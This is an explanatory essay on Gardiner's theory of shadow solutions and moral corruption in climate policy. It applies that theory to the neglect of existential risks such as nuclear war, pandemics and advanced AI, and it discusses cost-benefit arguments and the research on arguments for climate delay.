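# Shadow solutions and rationalized inaction in responses to existential risk

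## What is a shadow solution?

A shadow solution is an institutional response to a grave risk in which decision-makers profess concern, change little, and leave the burden to others, usually future generations. The term comes from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose main example is the UN climate process. At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, governments agreed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, a treaty in which they promised to protect the climate for present and future generations. Developed countries undertook to stabilise their emissions at 1990 levels by 2000. By 2013, global emissions were more than 40 percent above their 1990 level (Gardiner 2013). They reached a new high in 2024, up 2.3 percent on the year before, according to UN Environment Programme figures that *Paris in a Stormy Climate* (Gardiner 2026) cites against defenders of the process.

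Gardiner lists nuclear proliferation and artificial intelligence among the problems that plausibly share this pattern with climate change. This is why the idea matters for existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

Gardiner's definition has changed slightly. The 2013 essay describes shadow solutions as processes, proposals and agreements that "pay lip service to wider ideals" and deliver very little of substance. *We Never Had Paris* (Gardiner, 2026) instead defines them as serving the limited concerns of people with the power to influence policy, while leaders present them as victories for humanity and posterity. Both definitions include a professed concern for wider ideals. The focus on the concerns of the powerful also shifts burdens, since whatever the powerful leave undone falls on the poor, the unborn and nonhuman nature.

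The change in conduct has to be small in proportion to the danger that leaders say they are addressing, because on the newer definition a government could do quite a lot and still produce a shadow solution. Gardiner, drawing on his 2011 book *A Perfect Moral Storm*, imagines leaders who care only about their older citizens. They might pay for forty-year adaptation plans, armed forces and solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet), all of which could help people now alive, and still do little to cut emissions.

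### The perfect moral storm

Gardiner calls climate change a "perfect moral storm" to explain why governments would behave this way despite having the basic science. He takes the image from Sebastian Junger's account of the *Andrea Gail*, a fishing boat that met three storms at once. Gardiner's storms are obstacles to acting ethically, and each makes the others worse.

In *A Perfect Moral Storm*, an article that preceded the book, Gardiner (2006) starts from three features of climate change: its causes and effects are far apart, vast numbers of people and institutions contribute to it with nobody in charge of them all, and existing institutions are inadequate to address it. He then considers these features both across space and across time.

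Across space, they produce a familiar problem. Greenhouse gases alter the climate everywhere, regardless of where they are emitted, and no world government exists to restrain the emitters. Analysts usually model this as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which every country would rather all restrict their pollution than none do, but each does better by not restricting its own, whatever the others choose. Suppose two neighbouring states each gain 10 by polluting and do 15 worth of harm to the other. Each ends up at −5 if both pollute, compared with 0 if neither does. But polluting always adds 10 to a state's own score, so both pollute.

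This is fairly hopeful for a collective problem, because the two states can agree on penalties that make pollution unprofitable and use their other dealings, such as trade and security, as leverage. Gardiner thinks climate change is harder than the textbook case. Countries are unsure how badly warming will hurt them, fossil fuels support whole economies, and the poorer nations, which have emitted least, are the most exposed and the least able to hold rich nations to account. Still, states that represented their citizens in perpetuity would have good reason to build an enforcement system.

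The time dimension removes that reason. Gardiner cites David Archer's estimate that 17 to 33 percent of fossil-fuel carbon will still be in the atmosphere after a thousand years, and about 7 percent after a hundred thousand. People get the cheap energy now, while much of the damage comes well after the next election. Different generations also cannot unite into a single agent, as states in principle could.

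To this Gardiner adds a theoretical storm. Even the best moral and political theories handle scientific uncertainty, justice between generations and the value of nature badly. He grants that people have some guidance, since hardly anyone would defend imposing catastrophe on the future for the sake of modest benefits today. The trouble starts with the details, where clever arguments find room. Some economists, for example, favour moving slowly because future people will be richer and so should pay more. Gardiner asks whether they would be richer after a climate catastrophe, and why, even if they were, they should pay to clean up somebody else's mess. (In recent work he counts damage to other species as a further storm.)

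### The Pure Intergenerational Problem

To isolate the effect of time, Gardiner uses a deliberately stark model, the Pure Intergenerational Problem. Generations do not overlap. Each cares only about what happens in its own period and can affect only those who come after it. Two claims then hold:

- Almost every generation prefers the outcome in which all restrict pollution to the outcome in which all overpollute.
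- Each generation, when its turn to decide comes, does better by overpolluting, whatever the others do.

The "almost" is there because of the first generation. It inherits nobody's pollution, so universal restraint would cost it something and bring it nothing.

To illustrate this with the numbers from the two neighbouring states, suppose each generation gains 10 by polluting and reduces the next generation's payoff by 15. Let *x*ₙ be 1 if generation *n* pollutes and 0 if it refrains. Its payoff is then 10*x*ₙ − 15*x*ₙ₋₁, with nothing subtracted for the first generation. The table also gives a harsher variant, closer to Gardiner's 2026 model, in which each generation's pollution reduces every later generation's payoff by 15.

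| Generation | All refrain | All pollute, harming only the next | All pollute, harming every later generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| 2 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| 3 | 0 | −5 | −20 |
| 4 | 0 | −5 | −35 |

Every generation except the first would be better off in the column of zeros, but none has a self-interested reason to help bring it about. The second generation, for example, gets −5 by polluting and −15 by refraining if its predecessor polluted, and +10 by polluting and 0 by refraining if its predecessor refrained. Polluting leaves it 10 better off in both cases, and it can't undo the loss of 15 from its predecessor's pollution.

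The neighbours faced the same gains and costs, but they had remedies that generations lack. The first generation's restraint would cost it 10 and bring the second 15, so a contract in which the second paid the first 12 would leave both better off. But the second generation does not exist to offer the money until the pollution is already there. A fine above 10 would deter any polluter, but the people with a motive to levy it live after the polluter has died. Neighbours can also answer restraint with restraint and withdraw it if the other cheats, whereas the second generation cannot reward or punish the first. If it refrains, the benefit goes to the third, which cannot return the favour. The review of the 2011 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes this as an asymmetry of power, with no reciprocity between present and future and therefore no bargaining or checks and balances.

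Different motives or payoffs could change the result. Real generations overlap, and parents care about their children. Gardiner concedes that overlap complicates the picture but denies that it resolves the basic problem. Darrel Moellendorf disputes the payoffs. In *Intergenerational Tyranny and Capitalist Markets*, Fritsch (2026) reports that Moellendorf argues renewables have become cheaper than fossil fuels, so cutting emissions no longer requires the living to sacrifice for the unborn. If so, the 10 in the example would fall to zero or below, and the dilemma would disappear.

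The objection is serious because the whole argument rests on the gain from polluting. Fritsch replies that investors follow profit and not price, that fossil fuels remain the more profitable investment without massive state intervention, and that emissions have kept rising. If he is right, the 10 is real, but much of it goes to particular firms and their owners rather than to a whole generation. This would fit another possibility Gardiner allows for, that political and economic leaders look after only their own interests over the next few elections or business cycles.

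### Why the weak accord, and why the applause

The Pure Intergenerational Problem alone predicts pollution, but it doesn't explain summits, treaties or speeches about grandchildren. To explain those, Gardiner needs the further premise that people who pass severe burdens to the defenceless would rather not see themselves as doing so. He expects moral corruption to arise here. He uses the term to mean a distortion of moral thought and public argument in favour of those who gain from it, not bribery.

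A weak accord suits people in that position very well. Gardiner argues that a generation can negotiate an agreement with little substance, hail it as a great achievement, and so appear to take the problem seriously while exploiting its place in time. It need not admit this to others or, perhaps more importantly, to itself. On this account, much of what the accord provides is reassurance, and the celebration helps to provide it.

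Gardiner also expects shadow solutions to change as the danger grows and the decision-makers age. In his 2011 book, he sketched four generations of the rich and powerful in twenty-year periods beginning in 1990. He expected very weak action through 2009, modest improvement through 2029, and then more work to cut emissions, though the main effort would go into adaptation, military spending and geoengineering. At each stage, people could tell themselves that they had done badly before but were improving.

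This makes the theory harder to refute, because both inaction and limited action fit it. Gardiner accepts that only substantial progress of the right kind would rebut the charge. Evidence could therefore still refute the charge, but whether it does depends largely on how much progress counts as substantial, and a critic could fairly ask for that threshold in advance.

### Bargaining over which shadow to adopt

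International negotiations are often long and bitter, which looks like a point against all this. Why would governments fight so hard over something empty?

Commenting on the 2011 book, the philosophers Rory Smead and Ronald Sandler recommended a different model from game theory, the stag hunt. Each hunter decides independently whether to hunt hare or stag. One person can catch a hare, but catching a stag takes cooperation and brings a greater reward. Nobody gains by switching alone, whether everyone is hunting hare or everyone is hunting stag, but all are better off hunting stag. On this reading, weak climate policy is the hare and strong cooperation is the stag. Countries would prefer strong cooperation but have to find a way to move to it together.

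Gardiner (2013), in *Reflecting on A Perfect Moral Storm*, responds by asking whose interests the hunters represent. If governments favour the current generation, their weak policies may already be the stag, "the most desirable shadow solution", and helping them to coordinate would do nothing for the future. If governments do speak for future citizens, strong cooperation becomes a plausible goal, but it is hard to see why they would regard the present course, with its risk of catastrophe, as a tolerable hare. They might want to cut emissions whatever the others did, in which case the stag hunt is again the wrong model.

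Gardiner compares the bargaining itself to another game, the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Imagine two states choosing between treaty A, which spares one state's coal industry, and treaty B, which spares the other's farmers. A is worth 3 to the first state and 1 to the second, B is worth the reverse, and having no treaty is worth 0 to both. Each state wants a deal but prefers a different one, so the talks may well be long and difficult. Yet A and B could do the next generation the same harm. The difficulty of reaching an agreement is therefore no evidence that it protects anyone outside the negotiations, and Gardiner rejects the mere existence of a treaty as a measure of its success, however much diplomatic skill went into it. He offers this as a possible reading of the negotiations, and confirming it would require knowing what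 the governments were actually trying to get.

### Failure, compromise and fraud

Many agreements disappoint without being shadow solutions. In *We never had Paris*, Schmidtz and Shahar (2026) regard the failure of global diplomacy on a problem this difficult as normal and predictable, and see no need to explain it by a freak convergence of storms. Gardiner replies that he never meant a freak event, and that he claims to supply only a necessary part of the explanation. That leaves room for honest failure, in which the parties choose means that could plausibly reach the declared goal but still miss it. In a shadow solution, the means don't match the declared goal from the start. At Copenhagen in 2009, governments committed themselves to limiting warming to 2 degrees but left each country to pledge its own contribution, and by Gardiner's account the pledges did not come close to that target.

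Honest compromise is harder to distinguish from a shadow solution. Olivier Deleuze, then Belgium's energy minister, said of the Kyoto Protocol in 2001 that he could point to at least ten shortcomings but preferred "an imperfect agreement that is living" to a perfect one that did not exist. A negotiator who says this openly is not pretending that the job is done. But people usually defend compromise by saying that each side accepted its losses, and future people have not agreed to anything. Gardiner warns of "unholy alliances" in which today's rich and poor settle their differences by sharing the short-term proceeds of more fossil fuel, harming people not yet born.

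Compromise can also gradually become pretence. Daniel Sarewitz, who sat on a US policy panel on geoengineering, wrote that he and others conceded some points to gain others they cared about more. Gardiner suspects that in such settings some people endorse a broad package of emission cuts, adaptation and governance while expecting only a narrow part, such as modest research, to happen.

A shadow solution need not involve fraud, which requires somebody who knows the truth and conceals it, as when a company falsifies its emissions figures. Greenwashing, the use of misleading information to hide environmental abuse behind a good public image, often involves such concealment. Gardiner is concerned with how a whole public talks and thinks about a problem, and he says that his interest in moral corruption lies in "how to fight it, not who to blame for it". A treaty too weak to reach its own target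 may be a shadow solution even if the delegates who praise it are sincere.

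## Does buck-passing between generations explain the neglect of existential risks?

Gardiner had climate change in mind when he modelled buck-passing, in which each generation takes benefits now and leaves the burdens to later generations. Nuclear war, pandemics and advanced AI fit this model poorly because any of them could kill people alive today, including those who decide how much to spend on prevention.

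The model needs harm that comes later, benefits that come now, and victims who cannot object. The four risks meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Risk | Does the harm come later? | Who benefits now? | Can the victims object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Much of it, over centuries | Users and sellers of cheap energy | Future people cannot; poor countries can, with little leverage |
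| Nuclear war | It could come at any time | States that rely on deterrence | Living people can |
| Pandemics | They could come at any time | Taxpayers spared the cost of preparing; laboratories doing risky research | Living people can |
| Advanced AI | Unknown, possibly within decades | Developers, investors and users | Living people can |

Buck-passing still plays some part in the last three. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5 percent over a century. If that risk is constant, about 1.5 percentage points fall in the first thirty years and 3.5 in the remaining seventy. A generation that keeps its weapons for thirty years and then hands them on leaves its successors with more than two-thirds of the century's risk. But unlike the polluters in the Pure Intergenerational Problem, it also runs a serious risk itself.

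### What extinction changes

In his 2011 book, Gardiner wrote of climate change that "there is no one to properly hold us accountable". But future generations can at least condemn their ancestors, and in an interview with the Edinburgh University group CRITIQUE (2021) he discussed the risk that the young will severely censure the old. Extinction would leave nobody to do this, so people who care how posterity will remember them would lose that reason for restraint.

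Extinction also leaves no later generation to pass the burden to. Philosophers disagree about whether people who never come to exist have lost anything, and many people reject the idea that their absence would be an overwhelming moral loss. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites a survey in which only 23 percent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 percent when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences.

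Sudden extinction would kill the decision-makers too, which gives them a selfish reason to prevent it. For most people, that is probably a stronger motive than their reputation after death.

### The case from living people's interests

That selfish reason can be strong. In a country of 330 million people, a programme that cuts the chance of everyone dying by 0.1 percentage points saves 330,000 lives on average. Government agencies routinely put a price on such reductions in risk, using evidence such as what people pay for bicycle helmets and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. At $10 million a life, the programme is worth $3.3 trillion, without counting anyone not yet born.

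Shulman and Thornley make this argument for the United States with more cautious figures:

- They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a world population below 9 billion. Each American's chance of dying in one is therefore at least 5/9, and cutting the risk over a decade by 0.1 points saves about 181,500 American lives.
- They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, which gives $1.27 trillion.
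- They assume that the government pays all the costs at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7 percent a year leaves $646 billion.
- About 80 percent of this, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive.

The programme is expected to cost less than $400 billion and includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, taking US missiles off hair-trigger alert, and AI safety research. The average American would pay about $1,200 over the decade for about $1,570 worth of safety.

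The weak point is the estimate that the programme would reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar and think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely. But on these cautious assumptions, the benefit to living Americans would not cover a cost of $400 billion if the true reduction were below about 0.08 points.

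The bar also looks low only to people who think the danger is substantial. Shulman and Thornley start from Ord's estimates for the next century: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. These combine to about 17 percent, or 1.85 percent per decade, so the programme would have to remove only about a twentieth of the risk. But the estimates are judgements, and for the AI figure, Ord assumed in 2020 that there were even odds of human-level AI by 2120. The argument gets stronger if such systems arrive much sooner, because more of the danger then falls on people now alive, and weaker if Ord has greatly overestimated the danger from AI.

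The case for pandemic prevention does not depend on such forecasts. The economists Cutler and Summers estimated that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have struck about once a century. Cutting the annual chance of one from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the programme's pandemic measures would cost. The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019.

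If Shulman and Thornley are right, generational self-interest alone cannot explain the neglect, because a generation that cared only about itself would spend far more. This should trouble even people who think governments owe little to distant descendants. Marcello Di Paola, commenting on Gardiner's book, argued that governments have obligations first to their living citizens and then, less stringently, to the next couple of generations. Gardiner thinks this view bears a heavy burden of proof, since it would excuse severe harm to anyone born later. But a government that held it would still have strong reason to prevent a nuclear war.

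### Free-riding, imagination and short terms

Economists often explain inaction by free-riding between states. Sekeris (2015), in *Tragedy of the Climate Commons*, attributes the failure to act on climate change to the incentives around a shared resource, and denies that leaders are irrational. The same problem can arise with other global risks. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. By their cautious estimate, it is worth only $646 billion to the United States, so the country would not fund it alone. A coalition would gain by sharing the cost, but each member would still prefer the others to pay.

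Free-riding is a weaker explanation for neglect of the $400 billion programme, which would pay for itself even if no other country contributed. Competition between states and companies may matter more for AI, where each has a reason to skimp on safety to get ahead. Shulman and Thornley add that those who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to deploy a risky system.

Individuals can free-ride too. A citizen who spends a year campaigning for the programme bears the whole burden of that work but gets the same $1,570 worth of safety as everybody else. A whole generation could therefore want the programme while almost nobody found it worthwhile to campaign for it.

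Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, attributes the neglect of existential risks to psychology as well as politics. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can recall an example, and nobody can recall an extinction. They also grow numb to large numbers, so a billion deaths may move them little more than a million. Deterrence fails too, because the threat of a lawsuit or a lost election means little if the catastrophe would destroy the courts and the voters. A summary of Wiener's lecture from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, also titled *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, contrasts this with the ordinary tragedy of the commons, which societies can overcome by learning from experience. Wiener regards the fact that societies cannot learn this way from rare catastrophes as the best argument for precaution against them.

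Some game theorists have suggested that the main obstacle to a climate agreement may be that leaders don't grasp how serious the risk is. They expect better scientific understanding to help, because countries should want to survive an existential threat. Gardiner objects that this ignores buck-passing between generations, and that worsening climate change could set off something like an arms race between generations. His objection is much weaker for a nuclear war or a pandemic that could happen next year. A government that understood those dangers would have reason to protect its own members, so misperception is a more plausible explanation for neglecting them than for neglecting climate change.

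Short terms of office could cause even leaders who understand the danger to neglect it. By Shulman and Thornley's figures, the chance of a global catastrophe during a four-year term is about 0.7 percent. If the programme cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points over a decade, then in 999 of 1,000 cases it prevents no global catastrophe in that time. A leader would have to fund it now and would almost certainly have no averted disaster to show voters. This is also buck-passing, but from one administration to the next, and most of the people left at risk are current voters.

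### Jamieson and Gardiner on responsibility

The philosopher Dale Jamieson thinks the trouble lies in our concept of responsibility. He argues that our values developed in small, low-technology societies and lead us to expect harms whose causes are individual, easy to identify, and close in time and space. Climate change has none of these features. *Is no one responsible for global environmental tragedy?* (Gardiner, 2011) opens with Jamieson's warning that the global environment may be destroyed "yet no one will be responsible".

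Jamieson illustrates this with a series of cases about bicycles. When Jack steals Jill's bicycle, everybody sees a wrong. In the sixth case, Jack and many other people, just by getting on with their lives, prevent future people in another part of the world from having bicycles. Jamieson thinks most of us see our own emissions as we see this last case, and so do not see them as a moral matter.

Gardiner replies that people may fully understand the wrong and still lack the motivation to stop. Jamieson is an internalist about moral motivation, which means he holds that anyone who really appreciates a moral reason will be moved to act on it. On this view, inaction suggests that people have failed to understand. Gardiner takes seriously the externalist view that someone can see what is right and not want to do it. In that case, the fault is in our motives, and new moral concepts would not fix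 it.

Gardiner also gives an explanation that does not depend on this dispute. Citizens delegate many of their responsibilities to political institutions, and the better the institutions perform, the less citizens notice that the responsibilities were ever theirs. When the institutions fail, those responsibilities seem unfamiliar and extreme.

He imagines that every police officer in upstate New York resigns and law and order vanish from Albany. The city and state governments should step in, and if they fail, the federal government should. If all of them failed, other Americans would still have obligations, but their main duty would be to get the institutions working again or replace them. Only as a last resort would they have to take up arms and police Albany themselves.

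He also doubts the bicycle comparison, because the harms people fear from climate change are much worse than a lack of bicycles. He thinks throwing fireworks over the poor parts of town is a closer comparison. Ewan Kingston, assessing the debate, divides the climate problem into three parts and finds that Gardiner has identified only one of them.

Jamieson's argument is about environmental harm, and it applies unevenly to the other risks. It is easy to say who is responsible when a leader orders a nuclear strike. A laboratory that releases a pathogen, or a company that trains a dangerous AI system, may not be much harder to identify. Gardiner's point about delegation applies better, since few citizens think of preventing nuclear war or a pandemic as their own job.

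AI may also weaken people's sense of responsibility. In *The perfect technological storm*, Kaas (2024) describes three converging problems: AI systems are opaque, people trust machines too much, and it is hard to say who is responsible for the results. Kaas argues that together these problems can lull people into "moral complacency", in which they give up responsibility for decisions involving AI. The worry is greatest when machines replace people in work that requires judgement, because the machines can calculate extremely well but have no ethical commitments.

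These three problems can all arise without anyone gaining at the expense of later people. For example, a hospital manager could rely too heavily on an opaque system for ranking patients without wanting to shift a burden to anyone. Kaas's account could therefore help explain careless use of AI, but it is less directly relevant to why governments spend so little to prevent an AI catastrophe.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

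All of these explanations predict some neglect, so evidence that governments neglect a risk does little to decide between them. Evidence about which measures they neglect, and when, would help more.

Refuges offer a good test of the buck-passing explanation. A shelter from which a small group could rebuild civilisation would do little for most people now alive but might matter enormously to the long-term future. If buck-passing between generations were the main cause of neglect, governments would fund vaccines and protective equipment generously and neglect refuges. Low spending on biosecurity suggests that they neglect both. If so, some cause must lie within the present generation.

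Free-riding between states predicts a different pattern of neglect from buck-passing between generations. Governments would fund measures that are worth the cost to a single country acting alone, but neglect those that are worth it only to a group of countries acting together.

Wiener's explanation implies that spending should rise after a disaster that people remember vividly. Buck-passing gives no reason to expect this, since a disaster doesn't necessarily change who pays for prevention and who benefits. Shulman and Thornley report that US funding for pandemic prevention did not increase much after COVID-19. This counts against the idea that governments needed only a vivid example to act, although COVID-19 may not have made a far deadlier engineered disease easier to imagine.

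The electoral calendar should have less influence on officials with secure, long appointments. If such officials control their own budgets and still neglect the same risks as elected leaders do, the calendar is probably not the main cause of the neglect.

Jamieson's claim would need a different test. Researchers could describe the same number of expected deaths to two groups, attributing them to a single culprit for one group and to millions of contributors for the other. If people condemned the single culprit more strongly but were no more willing to pay for prevention, weak motivation would seem the better explanation. Gardiner agrees that how people see their emissions is an empirical question, but warns that knowing the answer may not explain why they see them that way, because moral corruption could produce the same perception. To check for moral corruption, researchers would also have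 to vary how much respondents stood to gain from delay.

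## How do people argue themselves out of acting?

Moral corruption works through arguments that people accept too easily because they like the conclusion. Gardiner takes the idea from Kant. Gardiner's 2011 book defines moral corruption as casting doubt on whether a moral demand is valid or strict, and then bending it to suit one's own wishes (quoted in Di Paola, 2013, *Climate Change and Moral Corruption*).

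In his 2006 article, Gardiner lists eight strategies that help this along. He does not define them, but their ordinary meanings are clear enough:

- Distraction is turning attention to something else. A minister asked about rising emissions talks about a tree-planting day.
- Complacency is being satisfied too soon. In the interview with CRITIQUE, Gardiner's example is acting as if "we can't be corrupt because we're doing something".
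- Unreasonable doubt is asking for more proof than one would ask for elsewhere. A homeowner insures against a fire that will probably never happen, but wants certainty about floods before paying towards a sea wall.
- Selective attention is dwelling on the considerations that favour delay. A factory owner studies the cost of a safety rule and skips the pages on the deaths it would prevent.
- Delusion is holding a belief that the evidence plainly rules out. A council keeps approving houses on land that floods every winter, convinced each time that it has seen the last flood.
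- Pandering is telling people what they want to hear. Gardiner opens the article with the columnist Robert Samuelson's complaint, about US social security, that politicians offer schemes that "seem to promise something for nothing".
- False witness is giving false testimony. A lobbyist tells a parliamentary committee that scientists are evenly divided, knowing that they are not.
- Hypocrisy is professing a standard and not keeping it. A government declares a climate emergency and approves a coal mine in the same week.

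A liar can use any of these, but complacency and selective attention don't require dishonesty, so they are the most likely explanations when sincere delegates praise an empty treaty.

### Selective attention

Gardiner discusses only selective attention in detail. Climate change is complicated enough that a person can always find some true and difficult consideration to dwell on. He observes that politicians emphasise scientific uncertainty, the threat to people's way of life, and economic calculations that heavily discount the future. They say less about the scientific consensus and what one generation does to the next.

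Discounting shows how much emphasis can matter. $1 million of damage a century from now counts for about $7,600 today at a discount rate of 5 percent a year, but about $370,000 at 1 percent. Economists have serious arguments for different rates, but a politician who quotes only the first figure makes the problem seem negligible without saying anything false.

Gardiner then raises the "very unpleasant thought" that scholars may be doing the same. Most analysts treat climate change as a conflict between states. This focuses attention on international politics and scientific uncertainty, which make action look difficult, rather than on the duties to future people that require it. Analysts also usually assume that each state represents its future citizens as well as its current ones, which excludes conflict between generations from the analysis.

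The two neighbouring states, which each gained 10 by polluting and did 15 worth of harm to the other, show the effect of this assumption. If governments count all the harm, each ends up at −5 when both pollute, so they have good reason to want a treaty with penalties. But if the harm arrives only after everyone now alive has died, and governments care only about the living, each gets +10 by polluting and 0 by refraining. They then face no dilemma, and an analyst who offers them a solution to one has misunderstood what they want.

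In his replies to critics, Gardiner says that a survey of climate game theory by Stephen DeCanio and Anders Fremstad assumes that countries gain no economic or geopolitical advantage if all pollute instead of all cutting back. They make this assumption even though they describe their treatment as exhaustive for simple two-player games relevant to the climate. Gardiner acknowledges that they show some unease about it late in the paper.

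None of this proves that scholars are corrupt, and Gardiner says only that they could be. They may have had innocent reasons for focusing on states, which negotiate the treaties, and for using the Prisoner's Dilemma, which was already a standard tool for studying them. A double standard would be better evidence of corruption, and Gardiner suggests one to CRITIQUE. Philosophers can raise sceptical doubts about the value of any being, including living humans, but he thinks people treat such doubts as a reason to hesitate mainly when future generations or animals are at stake.

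Suspecting people's motives for accepting an argument also doesn't refute it. The philosopher Gianfranco Pellegrino compares generations to rows of seats in a flat auditorium. Once the front row stands, everyone behind loses the view, and it gets no worse if the second row stands too. If climate change were like this, only the first polluters would have wronged anyone, and later generations would owe the future kindness but not justice. Gardiner worries that views like this play down concern for future people, but his effective reply is that emissions over the rest of this century will largely decide how much warming there is, so the generations in the middle can still do a great deal of harm.

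### John Dashwood's three thousand pounds

Gardiner's main illustration of moral corruption comes from the second chapter of Jane Austen's novel *Sense and Sensibility*. John Dashwood has promised his dying father to do everything in his power to make his stepmother and three half-sisters comfortable. His father named no sum, and John privately settles on £1,000 for each sister. He can easily afford the £3,000, which is nine months' income from the estate he has just inherited, worth £4,000 a year. Literariness' *Critical Analysis of Sense and Sensibility* (2021) points out that he and his small son were already wealthy. His wife Fanny talks him down to giving nothing in a single conversation.

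Gardiner's eight strategies fit the steps fairly well:

| What Fanny argues | Closest strategy | What John now plans to give |
|---|---|---|
| The gift would impoverish their little boy | Selective attention | £3,000, with misgivings |
| His father was probably light-headed when he asked | Unreasonable doubt | "Something", of no fixed amount |
| No brother on earth would do half so much | Pandering | £1,500 |
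| The women will have £10,000 between them and need no more | Complacency | £100 a year to their mother |
| Annuities never end, as her own mother found with three old servants | Distraction | £50 now and then |
| His father never had money in mind | False witness | Help with moving house, and presents of fish and game |
| Four women will live so cheaply that they could give John money | Delusion | The same |

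John finally decides that to do more would be "absolutely unnecessary, if not highly indecorous". This is the hypocrisy, because he still thinks of himself as a man keeping his word. Some of the other labels are debatable. For example, Fanny may believe her own account of the father's wishes, which would make it closer to delusion than to false witness.

Several of her arguments are sensible taken one at a time. An annuity of £100 would cost more than £1,500 if the stepmother lived more than fifteen years, and she is barely forty. But each argument starts from the figure set by the previous one, and John never goes back to check whether the result would make the women comfortable.

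In the abstract of the talk *Jane Austen vs Climate Economics*, Gardiner explains that the most sophisticated moral corruption makes use of values that people ought to respect. Fanny, for example, appeals to John's duty to his son instead of telling him that promises are worthless. Gardiner points out that her appeal assumes that one generation has obligations to the next.

Readers see through her partly because Austen helps them. Poovey (2019), in *Ideological Contradictions*, shows how the narrator's exaggerated sentences about the "dear little boy" shape the reader's response to the dialogue. People following a real policy debate have no narrator to guide them in this way.

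Di Paola objects that John made a promise, whereas people alive today have promised nothing to distant strangers or the unborn. Gardiner replies that governments made such a promise when they signed the UN climate convention, and that John would owe his sisters help even if his father had never asked. The reply is weaker for private citizens, who signed nothing, because Gardiner then has to rely on the claim that the duty exists without a promise.

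Di Paola's other objection is harder to answer. If corruption changes what people judge to be right, they can't rely on their judgement to rescue them from it. He thinks individuals should instead resolve to live differently, for example by growing food locally, and keep to this whatever other people do and whatever new arguments they hear. Gardiner finds this dogmatic because he thinks a virtuous person should stay open to reasons. Yet John's case gives Di Paola some support. If John had put the £3,000 in writing on the day his father died, Fanny would have had far less room to argue.

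### Denial and delay in real speech

Austen invented the Dashwoods, so their conversation can't show how often people reason like this. Two bodies of social research come closer.

The sociologist Stanley Cohen studied how people and governments respond to atrocities and suffering. In *States of Denial* (2001), he distinguished three kinds of denial. In literal denial, people say the harm is not happening. In interpretive denial, they accept the facts but give them a different meaning, as when a government calls a mass expulsion a transfer of population. In implicatory denial, they accept the facts and their meaning, but not the conclusion that they ought to act.

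Kari Norgaard found mostly implicatory denial in the rural Norwegian town she describes in *Living in Denial* (2011). During her stay in the unusually warm winter of 2000–2001, the snow came late and the lake ice was too thin for fishing. People knew about climate change and connected it with the weather, but hardly anyone raised it in local politics or let it affect daily life. Norgaard concluded that they were avoiding fear, guilt and helplessness, and that the customs of polite conversation helped them do so. When the subject did come up, they could say that Norway was a small country or that the Americans were worse.

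Her study covers one town in one winter, and silence is hard to interpret. Some residents may have kept quiet because they saw nothing useful to say. But her findings suggest a limit to Gardiner's list, which consists largely of ways to argue or mislead, because people who never discuss a problem hardly need an argument for ignoring it.

William Lamb and colleagues (2020), in *Discourses of Climate Delay*, classify what people say when they do talk. They leave out denial of the science and identify twelve common arguments for doing little or waiting, in four groups:

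| Group | Arguments | For example |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect responsibility | Individualism; whataboutism; the free-rider excuse | "Our emissions are tiny next to China's" |
| Push non-transformative solutions | Technological optimism; all talk, little action; fossil fuel solutionism; no sticks, just carrots | "We already have a world-leading target" |
| Emphasise the downsides | Appeals to social justice; appeals to well-being; policy perfectionism | "A fuel tax would hurt the poor" |
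| Surrender | Change is impossible; doomism | "It's too late anyway" |

"All talk, little action" is the closest to a shadow solution, because the speaker offers a target or a modest success as a reason not to do more. "Surrender" has no obvious counterpart among Gardiner's eight strategies, although despair excuses inaction just as well as complacency does.

Later researchers looked for such arguments in real speech. James Painter and colleagues (2023) studied television coverage of the 2021 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. They found arguments for delay on mainstream channels, where outright denial of the science was rare. Catherine Cherry and colleagues (2024) studied workshops in which members of the British public discussed low-carbon lifestyles. Some participants, for example, resisted personal responsibility or doubted that change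 was possible.

These studies show that people make these arguments, but coders can't tell from a sentence whether it is an excuse. A fuel tax may well hurt the poor, and Lamb and colleagues accept that people often build arguments for delay on legitimate concerns. One check would be to remove the problem and see how the objector responds. If the government offers to refund the tax to poor households and the objector then supports it, the concern was probably genuine. If the objector immediately finds another reason, the concern begins to look more like an excuse.

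### Arming the future

In climate policy, surrender can also lead to a proposal. In 2006, the atmospheric chemist and Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen called the hope of decisive emission cuts "a pious wish" and urged research into geoengineering. He had in mind spraying sulphate particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. Gardiner, in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?* (2010), reconstructs the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

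1. Cutting emissions is by far the best policy, but governments have made little progress and probably won't make much soon.
2. In about fifty years or more, people may therefore have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering.
3. Both are bad, but geoengineering is less bad, so they should choose it.
4. They will have that choice only if scientists start serious research soon.
5. So scientists should start now.

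Gardiner thinks many people find this argument almost irresistible. He objects first that research may help bring about the emergency by giving governments an excuse to keep emitting. Others are less worried about this possibility, which economists call moral hazard. Wagner and Zizzamia (2021), in *Green Moral Hazards*, examine the fear of technological fixes through American history and argue that dismissing solar geoengineering on these grounds is often unproductive.

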